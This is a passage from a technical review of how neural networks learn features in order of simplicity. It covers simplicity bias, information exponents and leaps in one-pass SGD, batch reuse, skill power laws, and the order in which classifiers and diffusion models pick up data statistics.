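For $c = 0.5$, the two clusters with label −1 become extremal directions, with strength 0.28 compared with 0.25 for $(-1,0)$. Most units with negative output weights now turn towards one of these clusters, so the network also uses the second coordinate. The linear feature's dominance in this example therefore depends on its size as well as its linearity.

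Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, prove a general result with a similar condition. The coordinates must be independent within each class. Exactly one must separate the classes linearly, with values of at least 1 in one class and at most −1 in the other. Each remaining coordinate must take the value 0 in one class and the values −1 and 1 in the other, possibly among other values. If an infinitely wide network in the rich regime converges, and some technical conditions hold, its units end up in two groups that use only the linear coordinate, however many other predictive coordinates there are. The result concerns the final solution, not the order of learning.

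Shah and colleagues proved their theorem for data with one linear coordinate, one three-band coordinate and many coordinates of pure noise. It holds even if the linear coordinate separates the classes by a much smaller distance than the banded one. The noise coordinates probably explain why this result differs from the small example. They largely determine which examples activate a randomly initialised unit, so the pushes on the banded coordinate nearly cancel from the start.

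These theorems assume that a single straight boundary can classify the data. In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) drop that assumption. They show that when the initial weights are small, the largest units cluster around a few directions that don't depend on the network's width, and keep those directions until the weights reach ordinary size. One of their datasets has four clusters at right angles around the origin, with opposite clusters sharing a label, so no straight line separates the classes. Almost all of the 4,096 units in their experiment ended up along the four cluster directions, so in this case the bias led to the right features and not to a linear rule. Their proof that the network keeps only these directions indefinitely assumes that a four-unit network converges in a particular way, which they checked by simulation.

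### How far the findings reach

Most of this evidence comes from features that researchers designed and combined. Morwani and colleagues offer a test that needs no designed features. They look for a small set of input directions that determines the network's output, then check whether a second network can classify well from the rest of the input. They report finding such a set, and a second network that classifies well without it, on Imagenette (a small subset of ImageNet) and on photographs of water and land birds. These results extend the finding to real images but don't show that the unused information was more complex in any exact sense.

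The theorems also assume small starting weights or a related scaling, though the effect appears more widely. Tsoy and Konstantinov trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on photographs from ten classes, each paired with a digit that identified the class. They then used the network's last-layer features to classify photographs paired with random digits. Accuracy peaked at about 45%, compared with roughly 90% for a network trained on the photographs alone. Their starting weights were 1/32 of the usual size, but the bias also appeared at the usual size.

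### More data can change the feature

In most of Shah and colleagues' experiments the simple feature was perfect, so a network gained no accuracy by learning another. When the simple feature is imperfect, the amount of data should matter. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model this choice as a problem of describing the training labels in as few bits as possible. The total is the number of bits needed to describe the classifier, plus the bits needed to correct its predictions on each of $N$ examples. If the complex classifier takes $\Delta L$ more bits to describe but saves $\Delta e$ bits per example, it becomes the better choice once

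$$N > \frac{\Delta L}{\Delta e}.$$

For example, a feature that takes 2,000 extra bits to describe and saves half a bit per example is worth learning once there are 4,000 examples.

Marty and colleagues tested the prediction on coloured handwritten digits. The task was to tell low digits from high ones, and colour was an easy but unreliable shortcut. With more training data, networks switched from using colour to using the digit's shape, and they needed less data to switch when the colour was noisier. In a second version, small watermarks predicted the label better than shape did, but using them meant memorising many patterns. With more data, networks switched from shape to the watermarks, which would fail on images from a new source. Across all settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

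This agreement is less independent than it looks, because Marty and colleagues estimated each classifier's description length from how quickly a network learns that classifier's feature alone as the data grow. Their theory predicts which of several features a network will use, given how hard each is to learn alone, but it does not explain why one is harder than another. Each candidate classifier also uses only one feature, so the theory predicts sudden switches between features, whereas the trained networks switched gradually.

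The account does help interpret Shah and colleagues' noisy experiment. Learning the bands saves one bit per example when they are the only feature, but only 0.1 bits when a simple coordinate already determines 90% of the labels. By the formula, a network would then need about ten times as many examples before it used the bands, so a training set large enough to learn the bands alone could be too small for the network to use them alongside the simple coordinate.

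More data made the learned function more complex in Marty and colleagues' experiments but simpler in Boursier and Flammarion's. The results differ because the simple solution misses a complex but useful feature in the first case and label noise in the second. The complex feature helps on every new example, so with enough data the total benefit outweighs the longer description it requires. Label noise has to be memorised one example at a time, and more data never shortens the description needed for each one.

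### Deeper ReLU networks

For ReLU networks with more than two layers, the proofs cover only the start of training. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* analyses how training leaves the saddle at zero. As with two layers, the weights first settle into a direction, which here spans all layers, and then grow along it. In the direction of fastest growth, the largest singular value of the weight matrix in layer $\ell$, counted from the input, exceeds the others by a factor of at least order $\ell^{1/4}$. Later layers are therefore closer to rank 1, and their ReLUs have less effect.

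Early layers can have rank above 1 even in the fastest direction. The paper gives an example of a three-layer network fitted to eight points evenly spaced around a circle, with alternating targets. The fastest direction with rank 1 in every layer has a speed of 0.41, while a direction with a rank-2 first layer has a speed of 0.5. Gradient descent found the faster direction more often in wider networks. In a deep linear network, by contrast, every layer has rank 1 at this stage.

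The theorem's constants are so large that, for these eight points, its bound would be useful only beyond about 100,000 layers, unless deeper networks escape much faster. The experiments are better evidence for ordinary depths. After the first drop in loss, a six-layer network trained on MNIST from small initial weights had one dominant singular value in every layer, most clearly in layers four to six. A second one appeared towards the end of training. The plateaus were more distinct with six layers than with four. It remains a conjecture that training continues through further saddles of gradually increasing rank, as in linear networks.

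## Targets built from few inputs: learning in steps from low to high degree

Unlike a fixed kernel, a network in the rich regime can give more weight to the few inputs that matter, but it first has to find them. The theory of this search assumes a large number $d$ of independent inputs, either random bits or Gaussian numbers, and a target that depends on only a few of them. A two-layer network trains by one-pass (or online) SGD, which uses fresh examples at every step, so the number of steps also measures how much data the network needs.

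Here a component of the target counts as simple if the network needs to start using only a few new inputs at once to learn it. Such components often have a low degree, but a high-degree component also counts as simple if the network already uses most of its inputs.

### A student that first copies the average of its teacher

Saad and Solla derived equations for a network of this kind in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* (1995). A second network, the teacher, supplied the targets, so they knew exactly what the trained network, the student, had to learn. In both networks, each hidden unit applies the S-shaped function erf to a weighted sum of the inputs, and the network adds up the hidden units' outputs. Only the student's input weights change during training.

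The equations describe training through the dot products between weight vectors. Those between student and teacher units measure how closely the student's units align with the teacher's, and those between student units measure how similar the student's units are to each other. When both networks have three units, 15 of these dot products are enough, however many inputs there are. According to Saad and Solla's companion paper, *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, the description becomes exact as the number of inputs grows.

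In the main example, the teacher's three units had perpendicular weight vectors of equal length. The student's error quickly fell to about 0.02, which is 4% of the error of a student that always outputs zero. It stayed there for a long time before falling towards zero. During this plateau, the student's units were almost interchangeable, and each overlapped equally with all three teacher units.

The student stops there because of the degrees of the teacher's components. Since erf is an odd function, the teacher's output consists of a linear part and parts of degree 3 and higher. The linear part depends only on the sum of the three teacher directions, so it contains no information about the individual directions, which first appear in the cubic part. Units with equal weights receive equal gradients, and Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient flow keeps them equal. The student can therefore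 leave the plateau only by amplifying small initial differences between its units.

These differences grow exponentially, and at a learning rate of 0.1 the equations give a time constant of $217d$ examples. Making the starting differences ten times smaller therefore lengthens the plateau by about $500d$ examples. Halving the learning rate doubles the plateau's length. Saad and Solla used starting overlaps below $10^{-12}$, but random weight vectors overlap by about $1/\sqrt d$, so a randomly initialised network with a thousand inputs would have a plateau several times shorter than theirs.

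The three units specialise simultaneously because the teacher's units are equally important. Saad and Solla found that with a graded teacher, whose units differ in importance, the student escapes in stages, starting with the most important unit.

*Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* (2019) describes the same plateau and specialisation, and notes that surplus student units have no teacher unit to match. In *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (2021), the plateau's length grew in proportion to the student's width, but its height did not depend on width. Several student units then specialised to the same teacher unit.

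### How the lowest degree sets the length of the search

When there is only one direction to find, a simple formula gives the length of the search. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) studied a broad class of such problems in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*. In one of them, the target is $f(v\cdot x)$ for an unknown direction $v$, and a single unit computes $f(w\cdot x)$ with the same function $f$. Both $v$ and $w$ have length 1, and the inputs are Gaussian. The correlation $m = w\cdot v$ measures the unit's progress towards the target direction. At a random start, $|m|$ is about $1/\sqrt d$.

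The function $f$ is a sum of Hermite polynomials, which begin with $z$, $z^2-1$ and $z^3-3z$ and are uncorrelated with each other for Gaussian inputs. If $u_j$ is the size of the degree-$j$ component of $f$, the average loss, apart from any noise in the labels, is

$$L(m) = 2\sum_{j} u_j^2\,(1-m^j).$$

While $m$ is tiny, the lowest power of $m$ outweighs all the others. Ben Arous and colleagues define the information exponent $k$ as the order of the first non-zero derivative of the loss at $m=0$. In this problem, $k$ is the lowest degree, other than zero, that appears in $f$. At first, the correlation therefore grows as

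$$\frac{dm}{dt} \approx c\,m^{k-1},$$

for some positive constant $c$. For $k=1$, it grows at a steady rate from the start. For $k=2$, it grows exponentially, so the search time is proportional to $\log d$. For $k\ge 3$, the time is roughly $1/\big((k-2)\,c\,m_0^{k-2}\big)$, where $m_0$ is the starting correlation. The weights of a mode in a deep linear network with $k$ layers follow the same formula. There, larger starting weights would shorten the wait, but here $m_0$ is about $1/\sqrt d$ for any random direction.

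One-pass SGD also has to cope with noise, because each gradient comes from a single example. With steps of size $\delta/d$, the search needs about $T = d^{k/2}/\delta$ steps for $k\ge3$. Over that time the noise moves $m$ by about $\delta\sqrt T/d$, and it would swamp the starting correlation unless this is at most $1/\sqrt d$. So $\delta$ can't exceed $\sqrt{d/T}$, and substituting this limit gives

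$$T \approx d^{\,k-1}.$$

Ben Arous and colleagues prove that one-pass SGD needs about $d$ examples when the exponent $k$ is 1, $d\log d$ when $k=2$ and $d^{k-1}$ when $k\ge3$, up to logarithmic factors. Once the correlation is sizeable, the rest of training takes about $d$ examples for any $k$. For $k\ge2$ and large $d$, SGD therefore uses nearly all the data to reach a sizeable correlation.

A small change to the target can greatly increase the number of examples needed. The function $z^3$ equals $(z^3-3z)+3z$, so it has a linear component and its exponent is 1. Removing that component leaves $z^3-3z$, whose exponent is 3. With 3,000 inputs, the number of examples needed rises from a multiple of 3,000 to a multiple of $d^{k-1}$, which is now 9 million. Ben Arous and colleagues ran $z^3-3z$ with this many inputs for 90 million examples, and the search took up most of that run. When they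 started the unit at a correlation of 0.5, it converged rapidly within a run of 1.5 million examples.

The exponent also depends on the model. If the unit applies a different function $g$, the product of the degree-$j$ components of $f$ and $g$ replaces $u_j^2$ in the loss. A linear unit trained to fit $z^2-1$ shares no component with its target, so training never finds the direction.

### Staircases and leaps

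When the target depends on several inputs, learning one of them can make the next easier to find. Compare two targets on random bits, written as 1 or −1:

$$x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad x_1x_2x_3 .$$

Both depend on the same three inputs and have degree 3. Suppose a hidden unit applies an activation function to $w\cdot x$, with starting weights of size $1/\sqrt d$. Its average correlation with the product $x_1x_2x_3$ is roughly proportional to $w_1w_2w_3$, and the same rule holds for the other terms. If we set the constants to 1, the first target moves the weights at the rates

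$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = 1 + w_2 + w_2w_3, \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} = w_1 + w_1w_3, \qquad \frac{dw_3}{dt} = w_1w_2 .$$

With 100 inputs, each weight starts at 0.1, and the three weights initially grow at rates of 1.11, 0.11 and 0.01. The weight $w_1$ grows immediately, which speeds up $w_2$, and the two together speed up $w_3$. For the lone product, only the last term of each equation remains, so all three weights start at a rate of 0.01 and each grows slowly until the others have grown. The times below show how long all three weights take to reach 1, without noise and with the error held constant.

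| Inputs $d$ | Starting weight | $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$ | $x_1x_2x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.4 | 99 |

The leap measures this difference. It is defined by writing the target as a sum of products of inputs and putting the products in some order. Each product then adds some number of inputs that have not appeared in earlier products, and the largest of these numbers is recorded. The leap is the smallest value of this maximum over all orders. The first target has leap 1 because each product adds one new input, while the lone product has leap 3. Abbe and colleagues give $x_1 + x_1x_2x_3 + x_2x_3x_4x_5x_6x_7$ as an example with leap 4, since its last product adds four inputs. Targets whose products add one input at a time, like the first one above, are called staircases.

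For Gaussian inputs, Hermite polynomials replace plain powers, and each new input counts as many times as its degree. So $x_1^3-3x_1$ has leap 3, which is also its information exponent. The information exponent describes only the start of training, whereas the leap also covers every later search.

Degree alone does not determine the order of learning; the leap matters too. If we add $x_5x_6x_7$ to the staircase $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + x_1x_2x_3x_4$, the network should learn the fourth-degree product long before the new third-degree one, which adds three new inputs at once. The steps go from low to high degree only when the low-degree terms help the network find the inputs of the high-degree ones.

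### The conjecture and its proof

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a target with leap $L$ takes one-pass SGD about $d^{\max(L-1,1)}$ steps. Each step computes a gradient over $d$ inputs, so the total computing time is about $d^{\max(L,2)}$. The conjecture is for fully connected networks whose starting weights favour no direction, and for targets that depend on a fixed number of inputs as $d$ grows. It allows exceptions at special values of the target's coefficients, because earlier work found some leap-1 functions of bits that two-layer networks don't learn this quickly.

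For a fixed kernel, the number of examples needed to learn a target of degree $D$ grows as $d^D$, whatever lower-degree terms the target contains. The comparison below, for three targets of degree 6, comes from a more general result by Abbe and colleagues.

| Target | Fixed kernel | One-pass SGD |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5x_6$ | $d^6$ | $d^5$ |
| $x_1x_2x_3 + x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5x_6$ | $d^6$ | $d^2$ |
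| $x_1 + x_1x_2 + \dots + x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5x_6$ | $d^6$ | $d$ |

When the target is a single product, feature learning saves only one factor of $d$. Most of its advantage comes from intermediate terms, which make the target much faster to learn even though they make its formula longer. These terms don't help a kernel, because learning $x_1x_2x_3$ does not change how it weights the inputs.

The proof covers a narrower case than the conjecture. The inputs are Gaussian, the activation is smooth, and the target is a sum of nested products, each containing all the inputs of the one before. Abbe and colleagues also changed the training algorithm, training the input weights first, with the output weights fixed, and then the output weights. During the first phase the network never fits the target, so its error keeps pushing the input weights up, and they had to cap these weights. The proof that the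 network finds the relevant inputs requires each product to add at least two new inputs. The proof that the network then fits the target covers a smaller class of targets and uses a specially chosen activation function.

With a constant step size, the theorem also doesn't show that the network makes small leaps as quickly as conjectured. It does give the right total time, most of which the largest leap takes up. Abbe and colleagues recover the faster times for small leaps by changing the step size between leaps, provided the leaps get larger during training. Their analysis leaves open whether the same sequence of plateaus occurs when a large leap comes before a small one.

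Their experiments used ordinary SGD on all layers at once. On 100 random bits, a two-layer network learned a sum of four products, with 1, 5, 9 and 14 inputs, in that order, with a plateau before each new product. They describe the learning times as roughly $d$, $d^3$, $d^3$ and $d^4$ steps, which fits leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5, but a single value of $d$ isn't enough to establish an exponent. In a five-layer network, the plateaus became more distinct as the number of inputs rose from 50 to 400.

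Staircase targets do not always produce plateaus. A two-layer network with 1,000 hidden units found the inputs of $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$ among 50 bits in fewer than 5,000 steps, without a plateau. With Gaussian inputs, a two-layer network also found the relevant inputs quickly but struggled to fit the three terms, and a deeper network did better. The leap measures how hard it is to find the relevant inputs, which can be easier than fitting the target.

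### Using the same examples twice

These exponents describe one-pass gradient descent with the usual loss, and other ways of training can be much faster. In 2023, Damian and colleagues reduced the number of examples needed to learn a single direction from about $d^{k-1}$ to $d^{k/2}$ by smoothing the loss, which means averaging it over nearby weights. For $k\ge3$, the derivation above gives the same number when noise doesn't limit the step size.

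Reusing examples can have a larger effect. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, took repeated gradient steps on one batch whose size was proportional to $d$. For a large class of targets, the network had a sizeable correlation with the relevant directions after two steps, regardless of the leap. This disproved a side conjecture by Abbe and colleagues that the amount of data would still have to grow as $d^{\max(L/2,1)}$ with reused examples. It does not affect their main conjecture, which concerns fresh examples.

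The second step helps because the first has already changed the weights in a way that depends on each example. A gradient step on an example with input $x$ and label $y$ adds a multiple of $y\,x$ to a unit's weights. When the same example is used again, the unit's input has shifted by an amount that depends on $y$. The new gradient therefore also contains higher powers of $y$, which may correlate with a direction that $y$ itself does not.

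For the target $y = z^3-3z$, with $z$ a standard Gaussian number, the average of $yz$ is 0, so the label's linear correlation with the inputs doesn't reveal the direction. The average of $y^3z$, however, is 324. In simulations with 5,000 inputs and a batch of 15,000 examples, a single ReLU unit learned this direction in two steps when it reused the batch, and learned nothing when it received a fresh batch each time. This choice of target and activation exaggerates the contrast, because a ReLU without a bias has no cubic component, so a unit trained only on fresh examples would have failed however long it trained.

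Reuse doesn't help with targets that have certain symmetries. Dandi and colleagues prove that if no function of the label correlates with any of the target's directions, the network learns none of them within any fixed number of steps. The fourth Hermite polynomial is an example. It gives the same label for $z$ and $-z$, so any function of the label also has the same value at both and is uncorrelated with $z$.

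The product $x_1x_2x_3$ also remains hard to learn. Changing the signs of both $x_1$ and $x_2$ leaves the label the same, so no function of the label can correlate with $x_1$. The theorem assumes Gaussian inputs, but the same symmetry holds for bits. The targets $x_1^3-3x_1$ and $x_1x_2x_3$ both have leap 3, yet reuse makes only the first easy to learn. The leap therefore overstates how hard some targets are for gradient descent in general. This shortcut does not help with parities, the standard hard case for a fixed kernel.

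The theorem also requires very large batches and fixed output weights, and it covers finding the directions but not fitting the target. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) addresses both for polynomials of a single direction. The limit in its title is about $d$ examples, roughly one for each unknown coordinate of that direction. Its experiment compared two ways of training the same two-layer ReLU network on a polynomial with information exponent 3. One run used fresh batches of eight examples, and the other took 16,384 steps on a single fixed batch. Reusing the batch again gave clearly better results.

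### Many separate skills and one smooth loss

In a staircase, learning each term makes the next one easier to find. When a task consists of many separate skills that don't help each other, more frequent skills are learned first. The five-skill parity experiment by Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, described earlier, uses such a task. Each example belongs to exactly one skill, so in the model they solved, training on one skill leaves the others unchanged. They also used the model to work out how the total loss falls when there are many more skills.

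They let skill $i$ appear with a probability proportional to $i^{-(\alpha+1)}$, where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. This is a power law, with a few common skills and a long tail of rare ones. By the mode equation, the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its probability, and therefore proportional to $i^{\alpha+1}$. After a training time $T$, the model has learned about the first $T^{1/(\alpha+1)}$ skills. The remaining loss is the total probability of all the others, which gives

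$$L(T) \propto T^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)} .$$

For $\alpha = 0.6$, the value used in the network experiment, a model trained ten times as long learns about 4.2 times as many skills, and its loss falls to 42% of its previous value.

Each skill still follows an S-shaped curve, but the curves increasingly overlap. The second skill takes three times as long as the first, while the eleventh takes only 16% longer than the tenth. A skill that starts at 0.1% of its final strength takes 64% as long to rise from 10% to 90% as it takes to reach 50%. By the tenth skill, several are rising at once, and their sum is a smooth curve. Each skill can therefore be learned abruptly even when the loss curve is smooth, and detecting this requires measuring the skills separately.

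The same model predicts how the loss depends on other resources. With unlimited training time and a dataset of $n$ examples, the loss falls as $n^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$, because rare skills may not appear in the data. If the model has room for only $N$ skills, the loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. The model can learn a skill from a single example because its parity functions are built in, but a real network needs more. Nam and colleagues therefore added a minimum number of examples per skill, estimated this minimum from the first skill, and used it to predict how much data the other four would need.

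The evidence is weaker for the smooth power law than for the order in which skills are learned. The five-skill experiment, which Nam and colleagues repeated with a transformer for training time, tested only how individual skills are learned. The power-law curves come from the solved model and depend on the assumptions that skill frequencies follow a power law and that all skills are equally hard. If some skills were lone products of many inputs and others had a staircase leading to them, frequency alone would no longer predict which were learned first.

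## Data statistics: means first, then covariances, then higher orders

In the theory of staircases and leaps, the inputs are independent random numbers and all the structure lies in the target. Real inputs also have structure. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph, for example, tend to have similar brightness. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) conjectured that a classifier uses this structure in a fixed order: first the average input in each class, then the way pairs of inputs vary together, and only later the relations among three or more. This is called the distributional simplicity bias, and in this sense a component of the task is simple if it shows up in a low-order statistic of the inputs.

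### Three orders in a three-pixel image

Take images of three pixels, each either bright (1) or dark (−1). Two classes of such images can differ in the following ways, with everything else random.

| Class A | Class B | Lowest order that differs |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 is usually bright | Pixel 1 is usually dark | First (mean) |
| Pixels 1 and 2 are equal | Pixels 1 and 2 are opposite | Second (covariance) |
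| An even number of pixels is dark | An odd number of pixels is dark | Third |

In the last row, every pixel is bright half the time in both classes, and no pixel gives any information about another. The classes differ only in the product of all three pixels, which is 1 in class A and −1 in class B.

A moment is the average of a product of inputs. A cumulant is a moment minus the part implied by the lower orders. The second-order cumulant of two inputs is their covariance, $\mathbb{E}[x_1x_2]-\mathbb{E}[x_1]\mathbb{E}[x_2]$. For a single input with mean zero, the fourth cumulant is $\mathbb{E}[x^4]-3\,\mathbb{E}[x^2]^2$, which is −2 for one of these random pixels and 0 for a Gaussian variable. All cumulants of a Gaussian above the second order are zero, so Gaussian data matched to the original means and covariances preserve only those two statistics. Gaussian copies of the two classes in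 the last row would have the same distribution.

### One neuron, three classifiers

Refinetti and colleagues derived the order for a single neuron with output $\sigma(w\cdot x)$, trained with squared loss on labels $y$ of 1 and −1. Up to a constant factor, gradient flow is

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \mathbb{E}\big[(y-\sigma(w\cdot x))\,\sigma'(w\cdot x)\,x\big].$$

Expanding the right-hand side in powers of $w\cdot x$ gives a first term proportional to $\mathbb{E}[yx]$, which depends only on the class means. Each further power of $w\cdot x$ adds another factor of $x$, so the term of order $k$ contains averages of products of $k+1$ components of $x$. While $w\cdot x$ is small, the low-order statistics dominate.

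In their task, the first two inputs, $(x_1, x_2)$, lie in one of two rectangles, depending on the class, and all other inputs are noise. In a version with simpler numbers, the rectangles are centred at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ and extend 3 units to either side along $x_1$ but only 0.9 along $x_2$, so the sign of $x_2$ always gives the class.

| Statistics used | Weights on $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Angle to the best weights | Errors |
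|---|---|---|---|
| Means | 1 and 1 | 45° | 16.7% |
| Means and covariances | 1 and 11.1 | 5.1° | 0.3% |
| Higher orders as well | approach 0 and 1 | approaches 0° | approach 0% |

The first classifier weights each input by the difference between its class means. The second also divides by the variance within a class, so it relies less on the widely scattered $x_1$. So far, the neuron does what linear regression would do. A little weight on $x_1$ would help if the classes were Gaussian, because they would overlap slightly along $x_2$. But the rectangles have sharp edges and don't overlap, and the fourth cumulant is the lowest-order cumulant that reflects this. The resulting correction to the weights points within half a degree of the best direction. It has to use the cumulant within each class, because when Refinetti and colleagues used the raw fourth moment, the correction pointed the wrong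 way.

They confirmed the sequence by training the same neuron on the rectangles and on two Gaussian copies, one matching only the means of the rectangles and the other matching both the means and the covariances. All three runs had the same accuracy at first. The neuron trained on the means-only copy stopped improving at the first classifier, and the one trained on the other copy stopped later, at the second. The neuron trained on the rectangles eventually made no errors.

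The derivation treats the data as only slightly non-Gaussian. Refinetti and colleagues say that it does not readily extend even to two-layer networks, for which they relied on experiments.

### Copies of CIFAR-10

The copies can be used with networks of any size. Refinetti and colleagues built several copies of CIFAR-10, trained a network on each from the same starting weights, and tested every network on the real images. As long as a network trained on a copy matches the accuracy of one trained on the real images, the copy contains all the information that has affected accuracy up to that point in training. The table gives the results for ResNet18.

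| Copy | Statistics it preserves | Keeps up for about |
|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian per class | Means and covariances | 50 steps |
| Images from one generative network (a Wasserstein GAN) per class | These and some higher orders | 1,000 steps |
| Images from a diffusion model, labelled by a classifier | These and more of the higher orders | 2,000 steps |

At 128 images per step, the Gaussian copy is enough for the first 50 steps, or 6,400 images, which is about an eighth of one pass through the training set. 2,000 steps cover only about five of the 200 passes in training.

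The same order appeared in a fully connected two-layer network, the small convolutional network LeNet, the much deeper DenseNet121 and a vision transformer. It also appeared in a ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet, whose weights were large and strongly correlated from the start. Unlike most of the derived orders, this one therefore does not depend on small random starting weights.

The experiment shows that networks use Gaussian statistics before non-Gaussian ones, but not that they use third-order statistics before fourth-order ones. No distribution can match the images' cumulants up to the third or a higher order and have only zero cumulants beyond it, so the later copies had to come from generative networks. Their third and fourth cumulants probably both differ from those of the real images. The accuracies still agreed for hundreds of steps after the Gaussian copy began to give lower accuracy,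 so Refinetti and colleagues suggest that networks use only part of each cumulant at that stage.

The results on CIFAR-100 were weaker. The two-layer network and LeNet again matched the Gaussian copy early on, but the deeper networks departed from it almost immediately. This may be partly because each class has only 500 training images, too few to estimate the covariances of 1,024 pixels well.

Matching accuracy also doesn't show whether the network trained on real images relies on the same statistics as the one trained on the copy. To check this, Belrose and colleagues reversed the design. They trained modern image networks, including ConvNeXt V2 and Swin Transformer V2, on real images and tested them on copies throughout training. Accuracy on copies with only first-order statistics peaked early, and accuracy on Gaussian copies peaked later and higher. They also edited real images of one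 class to have the mean and covariance of another. After about 1,000 steps, ConvNeXt assigned over 40% of the edited images to the new class, compared with 10% by chance. This evidence is more direct because changing an image's low-order statistics often changed the network's classification.

Later in training, accuracy on the Gaussian copies fell again, often to below chance. Gaussian copies of photographs look like coloured noise, and a fully trained network may respond erratically to them. On MNIST, where the copies are still recognisable digits, accuracy hardly fell. The fall may therefore not be a real difference from linear networks, in which a learned mode usually stays learned.

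### Why higher orders need more examples

Bardone and Goldt (2024), in *Sliding Down the Stairs*, worked out how long the step from covariances to higher orders should take. One class in their model is pure Gaussian noise. The other differs from it along three directions:

- Along $m$, its mean is shifted.
- Along $u$, it has extra variance, because each example contains a random Gaussian multiple $\lambda$ of $u$.
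- Along $v$, each example contains a random sign $\nu$ times a fixed amount, rescaled so that the variance is the same as that of the noise. If $\lambda$ and $\nu$ are independent, $v$ leaves no trace in the mean or the covariance and first appears in the fourth cumulant.

For the proofs they dropped the mean and trained a single neuron by one-pass SGD, keeping its weight vector $w$ at length 1. Let $\alpha_u$ and $\alpha_v$ be its overlaps with the two remaining directions. A statistic of order $p$ involves $p$ inputs at a time. One of them gives the direction of the push on $w$, and $w$ itself weights the other $p-1$, so the push is proportional to the overlap to the power $p-1$. While the overlaps are small, the leading terms are

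$$\frac{d\alpha_u}{dt} = a\,\alpha_u + c\,\alpha_v, \qquad \frac{d\alpha_v}{dt} = c\,\alpha_u + b\,\alpha_v^3 .$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ are positive, and $c$ is zero if $\lambda$ and $\nu$ are independent.

As in the search for a target direction, both overlaps start at about $1/\sqrt d$, so the order of the statistic plays the role of the information exponent. SGD needs about $d\log^2 d$ examples to find $u$ from the covariance, but about $d^3$ to find $v$ from the fourth cumulant.

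This is too slow to explain how quickly networks move beyond the covariances on images. Bardone and Goldt therefore let $\lambda$ and $\nu$ be correlated, for instance by making $\nu$ the sign of $\lambda$. Then $c$ is positive, and the exponential growth of $\alpha_u$ speeds up the growth of $\alpha_v$. If $a=b=1$ and $d=10{,}000$, both overlaps start at 0.01. With $c=0$, $\alpha_u$ reaches 0.5 at $t=3.9$, while $\alpha_v$ takes until about $t=5{,}000$ to do so. With $c=0.1$, $\alpha_v$ is at 0.058 when $\alpha_u$ reaches 0.5. With $d=1{,}000{,}000$, it is at 0.050 at that point, even though it started at 0.001. The effect of $\alpha_u$ on $\alpha_v$ hardly depends on $d$, so it removes the main obstacle to finding $v$.

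The effect resembles a staircase, except that the structure is in the inputs instead of the target. It occurs only if the amounts of $u$ and $v$ in each example are correlated. Reducing the angle between the directions $u$ and $v$ does not produce it.

The proofs allow a direct comparison for steps slightly smaller than $1/d$, where one-pass SGD finds $v$ with about $d^2\log^2 d$ examples if the amounts are correlated but needs at least about $d^3$ if they are independent. Larger steps reduce the number for correlated amounts to $d\log^2 d$, but then the proof for the independent case covers only a short run. The speed-up also requires $\alpha_u$ and $\alpha_v$ to start with the same sign, which happens in half of all runs. A wide network will almost always have some neurons that meet this condition.

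In simulations with 128 inputs and 512 hidden units, a two-layer network began to use the higher orders after about 10,000 steps with correlated amounts and after more than a million with independent ones. Because the correlation makes $v$ visible in the covariance, Bardone and Goldt checked whether the network still used the higher orders. They tested it on a Gaussian copy of the data with the same covariance. Its results on the copy and the real data began to differ after about 10,000 steps, so it was using higher orders by then. The covariance apparently gives some neurons an initial overlap with $v$, which the higher orders then amplify.

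Correlation also removed the long plateaus from the loss curve, making it look much like the same network's loss curve on CIFAR-10. Correlated structure could therefore plausibly explain fast learning on images, but nobody has yet identified the corresponding directions in CIFAR-10 and measured their correlation.

### Diffusion models

The studies above concern classifiers, which learn what distinguishes one class from another. A diffusion model learns the distribution of the images themselves, without labels. In *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models, from easy to hard*, Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026) tested whether it learns statistics in the same order. They trained a U-Net to remove noise from greyscale CIFAR-10 images and measured its loss on real images and on two Gaussian copies, one with the same mean as the real images and one with the same mean and covariance.

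At first the loss was the same on all three. The network then began to do worse on the copy with only the mean. For about 1,000 steps, it removed noise from the second copy as well as from real images, so it was not yet using statistics that involve more than two pixels. After that it did better on the real images. An experiment on photographs of faces gave the same sequence, with noisier curves.

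The solvable model of Bardone and colleagues uses the same directions $u$ and $v$, without the shifted mean. The denoiser has a single neuron and outputs $-x-\sigma(w\cdot x)\,w$. They define a diffusion information exponent $k$ as the lowest order of statistic that is present in the data and that the denoiser can use, given its loss and activation. This exponent determines how many examples the denoiser needs, just as the information exponent does for the classifier, so the results match. The denoiser needs about $d^3$ examples to find $v$ alone, for which $k$ is 4, but only about $d\log^2 d$ if it can use the correlation with $u$.

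For images of 1,024 pixels, $d^3$ is about a billion, but the U-Net moved beyond the Gaussian copy after some 100,000 images, counting repeats. Bardone and colleagues point out that even $d^2$ examples, the likely requirement for better algorithms than one-pass SGD, would be more than the U-Net needed. For images, they suggest thinking of $u$ as a broad pattern of light and dark and of $v$ as a filter that responds to a local edge. The correlated model would apply if the broad pattern carries information about the edges. The comparison is rough because the U-Net was trained with Adam rather than SGD and has an architecture designed for images.

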